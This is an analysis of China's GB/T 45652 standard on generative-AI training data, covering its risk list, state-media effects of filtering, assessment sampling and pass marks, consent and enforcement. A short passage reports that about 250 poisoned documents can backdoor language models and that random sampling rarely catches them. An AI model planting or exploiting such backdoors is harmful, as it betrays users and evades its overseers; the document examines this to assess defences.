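A provider can comply with GB/T 45652 without gaining any of this protection, because the 29 risks don't explicitly include knowledge of weapons. Instructions for an attack might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, but a published virology paper like those O'Brien and colleagues filtered out probably would not. TC260-003 told providers to be alert to the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons or write malware. It also urged caution about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, but GB/T 45652 contains neither warning.

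The evidence is less encouraging for many of the listed risks. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that removed toxic and other harmful text from training data. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on the unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, the standard's filtering rule would do most to protect trade secrets and personal information, and least to prevent discrimination.

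### Political content

Filtering can also change the balance of the remaining data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared about 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset taken from the web, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found long shared passages in 1.64 percent of the documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the name. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove the rest.

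To measure the effect, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese text and asked it 144 questions about China. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web text had weaker effects. Llama 2 was originally trained on relatively little Chinese, so the same articles might affect a model trained mainly on Chinese data less.

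The 29 risks can include criticism of the state but do not include state media, so filtering for them can raise state media's share of the training data. For example, if a developer has 100 documents about a political leader, of which 24 repeat state media and 30 are critical, removing the critical ones raises the share of state media from 24 to 34 percent. These figures are hypothetical. Waight and colleagues added state media to a model's training but did not test the removal of criticism.

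Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated the tests in 2026 and found that every current model he tried still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that training data contains state media from 136 countries, so data from abroad would not necessarily be neutral either.

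Chinese models also refuse many political questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 percent of the time, and the five American models less than 3 percent. The language of the question made much less difference than whether the model was Chinese or American. Pan and Xu concluded that differences in training data could not fully explain the gap, and suggested that companies were restricting answers to comply with regulation.

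Comparing languages cannot rule out deliberate filtering as a cause, because a provider that follows the standard also filters its English data. The regulator has certainly pressed companies on their data. Pan and Xu cite its account of a campaign between April and July 2025, during which the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable sources and adopted strict rules for web crawling.

Refusals more likely come from later training and from filters on the model's output. Missing data might instead lead a model to make things up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. Two other Chinese models did no worse than the American ones. If gaps in the training data cause some of these errors, stricter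 filtering would lead to more false information, which can itself be one of the 29 risks.

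## Testing compliance, and what the tests can miss

Chapter 7 of GB/T 45652 turns the rules into 50 items that an assessor can check. For each item, it specifies what the assessor inspects and the expected result. The items fall into seven groups: one for the general requirements, and three each for pre-training and fine-tuning data (collection, processing and use). The assessor judges each group compliant or non-compliant. A group is non-compliant if any compulsory item in it fails, so a provider with excellent filters but no copyright complaints channel would fail on processing.

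The February 2024 document, TC260-003, was more lenient. In CSET's translation, an assessor could conclude that a provider had "partially met" the requirements, and a provider that failed an item could show that it had achieved the same level of safety another way. GB/T 45652 offers neither option. It also doesn't explain how to combine the seven verdicts, though a provider claiming to follow the whole standard would presumably need to pass every group that applies to it.

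### The ten optional items

Ten of the 50 items are optional, because the rules behind them use "should".

| Group | Items | Optional items |
|---|---|---|
| General requirements | 15 | Level 3 system protection; making deleted data unrecoverable; a data security team and a department to supervise it; finding and repairing poisoned data |
| Pre-training: collection | 8 | None |
| Pre-training: processing | 11 | Regular security tests of platforms and tools; de-identifying personal information; filters adapted to each language |
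| Pre-training: use | 3 | None |
| Fine-tuning: collection | 6 | Data certified by the industry or a recognised third party |
| Fine-tuning: processing | 3 | Checking data against human values |
| Fine-tuning: use | 4 | A mechanism for judging data quality |

The wording may make some of these items compulsory for fine-tuning data. The processing group for fine-tuning requires the provider to achieve the expected results for pre-training, but does not repeat that three of them are optional. A literal reading makes de-identification optional for a web crawl but compulsory for fine-tuning examples. The drafters probably did not intend this, since clause 6.2 only carries over the original rule, which is a recommendation.

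### What an assessor samples

For most items, the assessor reads policies, contracts and logs, or talks to staff. Only a few require opening the dataset itself.

| What the assessor samples | Minimum sample | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Records of source assessments | 10% of records | The provider did not collect or train on sources over 5% |
| Source information in the metadata | 1,000 items for each type of source | Every item carries the required details |
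| Processed data, for illegal and unhealthy information | 1,000 items | None, or the provider recorded it and did not train on it |
| Processed data, for intellectual property | 1,000 items | No major infringement, or the provider dealt with it lawfully |
| Filtered fine-tuning data | 10% or 1,000 items | No known safety risks; people have authorised any personal information left in |
| All training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
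| All training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |

The check on sources is weaker than it looks. The assessor examines the percentages in the provider's own records, apparently without resampling the sources. If only one record shows that the provider used a source over the limit, an assessor who reads a tenth of the records has a 90 percent chance of missing it. With ten such records, the chance of missing them all is about 35 percent.

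The checks on processed data are much stronger than in the 2024 draft, which set the minimum sample at 100 items. If 1 percent of a dataset is objectionable, a sample of 100 contains no objectionable items about 37 percent of the time, while a sample of 1,000 almost always contains some. The draft required the assessor only to check whether the provider had recorded its search for risky content, whereas the final version also requires the assessor to look at the content.

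The final version is less demanding on intellectual property. It drops the draft's manual check of 4,000 items, which was meant to show whether the provider's records of infringement risks were accurate, and keeps the sample of 1,000.

### The 96 and 98 percent marks

The tests in the last two rows of the table, including their sample sizes and pass marks, come from section 9.2 of TC260-003. They reappeared in the draft of GB/T 45652, completed four weeks after TC260-003 came out, and in the final versions of both GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45654. None of these texts explains why TC260 chose 96 and 98 as the pass marks.

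At 96 percent, a sample of 4,000 may contain up to 160 objectionable items. The chance of passing depends on how much of the whole dataset is objectionable:

| Objectionable share | Expected number in the sample | Chance of passing | Number in a dataset of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | Over 99.9% | 3 million |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% | 3.5 million |
| 4% | 160 | 52% | 4 million |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% | 4.5 million |
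| 5% | 200 | 0.2% | 5 million |

The test is therefore good at distinguishing a dataset that is 3 percent objectionable from one that is 5 percent objectionable, and a bigger dataset doesn't need a bigger sample. But the test doesn't limit the total number of objectionable documents, which can run into the millions. The figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every objectionable item. If they overlook one in five, a dataset that is 5 percent objectionable will appear to be 4 percent objectionable and pass about half the time.

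The standard does not prohibit a provider from drawing a new sample after failing. If 4 percent of the data is non-compliant, a provider that can draw up to three samples has about an 89 percent chance of passing at least once. An assessor could prevent this by fixing the sample in advance and reporting every attempt.

For a dataset of 100 million documents, the software check covers a tenth, or 10 million, of which up to 200,000 are allowed to be objectionable. A sample this large gives an almost exact measure of what the software flags, but the software may be wrong. A dataset that is 4 percent objectionable would pass if the software detected fewer than half of the objectionable items and raised no false alarms. A clean dataset would fail if the software wrongly flagged 3 percent of the sample, unless someone reviewed those 300,000 items by hand.

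### Two tests that do not fit together

The check on 1,000 processed items is far stricter than the manual check of 4,000 items, which has a 96 percent pass mark. It allows no illegal and unhealthy information unless the provider has recorded it and kept it out of training. A dataset with 3 percent objectionable content would almost certainly pass the manual check and fail this one. Even at 0.3 percent, a sample of 1,000 would contain at least one objectionable item about 95 percent of the time.

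If assessors apply the stricter test literally, the 96 percent mark hardly matters, and few large web datasets are likely to pass. Letting a provider pass after deleting and recording whatever the assessor finds could reconcile the tests, but it would defeat the purpose of sampling, because removing 30 items from the sample leaves the rest of the 3 percent in the dataset. The standard does not address whether a record made after the assessor's discovery counts.

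The two tests also use different terms. The smaller one checks for "illegal and unhealthy information", meaning the 29 risks. The larger one checks for "safety risk content" (安全风险内容), which the final standard does not define. The draft defined it as the 29 categories in its appendix, but TC260 removed that appendix.

Assessors will probably keep using the 29 risks. They could also argue for 31, since TC260-003, the source of the pass marks, also counts inaccurate and unhelpful content in demanding fields. The choice could determine whether a medical dataset passes, because outdated advice on thousands of pages might count against the 96 percent mark only if assessors use all 31.

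### How a poor dataset could pass

The standard does not stop a provider from using the same classification model to filter its data and then to grade the result. Suppose 5 million of 100 million documents are objectionable, and the provider's filter finds only 2 million of them. After deletion, about 3.1 percent of the remaining documents are objectionable. If the provider runs the same filter again, it will flag nothing, and the data will be graded 100 percent clean. The manual check is unlikely to expose the problem, since 3.1 percent is well below its limit. A different model that recognised 80 percent of the remaining objectionable documents would flag about 2.4 percent of the data, and the provider would fail.

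TC260-003 does not require separate models either. In CSET's translation, it sets a minimum quality for the keywords and models used in assessment, including coverage of every listed risk, but a provider can meet that minimum with its existing filter. A third-party assessor with its own software would be a better safeguard, though GB/T 45652 does not require one and sets no qualifications for assessors.

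The standard requires the assessor to select items "randomly" (随机) for the manual check, but omits this word for the software check. The omission is probably accidental, since TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 both require a random sample for both checks. Under the literal wording, however, a provider could run the software check on the cleanest tenth of its data, such as a licensed collection of textbooks.

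The checks can also miss problems concentrated in a small part of the dataset. GB/T 45652 requires a sample of 4,000 items drawn from all the training data together. If a dataset of 100 million items includes 500,000 videos, the sample will contain about 20 of them. The dataset would pass even if every video were objectionable. In the version that CSET translated, GB/T 45654 avoids this by requiring 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or video. A provider that follows GB/T 45654 on this point will satisfy both standards.

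The 4,000-item minimum also applies to fine-tuning data, but a developer may have only 3,000 examples. The sensible solution is to check every example, though the standard does not mention this case.

### Consent

The consent test is too strict. A provider can pass it only by showing a record of authorisation, although the rule itself accepts other legal grounds. Since the item is compulsory, a provider that lawfully uses public information without consent could fail the whole collection group.

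The Standardization Administration of China's 2024 draft accepted other legal grounds in both the rule and the test. GB/T 45654 does too, and its assessors look for personal information in 4,000 items drawn from all the training data. The narrower test in GB/T 45652 therefore looks like a drafting error. Until TC260 corrects it, a provider relying on another ground depends on its assessor following the rule rather than the test.

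### Poisoned data

Random sampling is a poor way to find a small number of documents planted by an attacker. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in language models of several sizes. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the study doesn't show that causing more harmful behaviour would be as easy.

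If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a sample of 4,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including at least one of them. A reviewer might not recognise it, and even if they did, the dataset would still pass because 160 objectionable items are allowed. The software check would cover about 25 of the poisoned documents, but a model trained to recognise obscenity or discrimination would probably not flag them. Catching them requires a search designed to detect poisoning, which is one of the ten optional items.

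The backdoor inspections in GB/T 45654 only partly fill this gap. Under that standard's reference methods, an assessor reviews the provider's technical plans and inspection records but does not have to test the model independently.

### Is a low bar enough?

A defender of the standard could reply that it is a baseline and not the only line of defence. The introduction to GB/T 45654 does describe the purpose of such standards as setting "safety baselines", and that companion document tests the model's answers as well as its data. The main tests, in CSET's translation, are:

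- **Safe answers.** The assessor selects at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, which covers all 31 risks. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of those risks.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should not answer.
- **Excessive refusals.** The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of another 300 or more questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history.

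The test of safe answers applies to the model's original output, before any output filter has changed it. A model that learned racist language from documents the data filter missed could therefore fail, even if its training data passed. This makes the 96 percent mark more defensible, because users care about what the model produces, and a few million poor documents may have little effect on that.

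The argument is weaker for harms that do not show up in a model's answers to test questions. Testing a chatbot will not show whether thousands of people consented to the use of their medical records. It is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger. The 90 percent pass mark is also low, since a model can give 100 risky answers to 1,000 questions and pass.

### Who uses the standard?

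The Cyber Security Association of China's later guidelines on AI services for minors list GB/T 45652 as a normative reference, alongside GB/T 45654, and cite its 5 percent limit for raw data. The guidelines go further than the standard by ruling out training on any dataset that contains illegal and unhealthy information. A developer whose data is 97 percent clean could therefore pass the final check in GB/T 45652 and still fall short of the guidelines. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Ant Group helped to draft both the standard and the guidelines, so these large companies know the standard.

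*Specification for data security governance of generative AI* (2026), a draft from a metrology and certification association in Xi'an (西安市计量标准检测认证协会), sets its own rules on sources, training data and audits. It cites three national standards on security and personal information, but not GB/T 45652.

Researchers have also started to build the standard into software. *MASCRDM* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of five AI agents that monitors a language model during training and suggests corrections. Lawyers helped to compile its database of rules from 13 laws, standards and other documents, including GB/T 45652, GB/T 45654 and the EU's data protection regulation.

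So far the system covers only bias and discrimination, and it would not establish compliance even there. It checks for nine kinds of bias but not for bias based on region or occupation, both of which the Chinese list names. The nine include physical appearance and sexual orientation, which are not on that list. The system can rewrite a biased example or reduce the example's weight in training to 30 percent of normal. GB/T 45652 requires providers to remove discriminatory content, so reducing its weight would not be enough.

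### Enforcement

CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in China's AI industry. The same doubt applies at least as strongly to GB/T 45652, which has a weaker connection to filing. Companies in a hurry have reason to skimp on expensive work, such as obtaining consent, reviewing copyright and building filters for every language. Sampling is less likely to be an obstacle, because one person spending 30 seconds per item could check 4,000 short texts in about 33 hours.

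The regulator pays attention to training data, as in the 2025 campaign during which Baichuan changed its sources. That campaign ended in July, more than three months before GB/T 45652 took effect, so it is not evidence that anyone enforces this standard. Penalties may not be clear evidence either, because a regulator can impose one without mentioning a recommended standard.

Outsiders will also find it hard to judge compliance, because GB/T 45652 does not require providers to publish their assessments, name their assessors or disclose how many items failed. This is a wider problem in AI governance. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot easily tell from company statements alone whether safeguards are fully in place. It found relatively stable arrangements for data governance, supply chains and open-source AI in only five of the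 24 countries it assessed. Tan Zhixing of Zhongguancun Laboratory contributed to the report and also helped to draft GB/T 45652.
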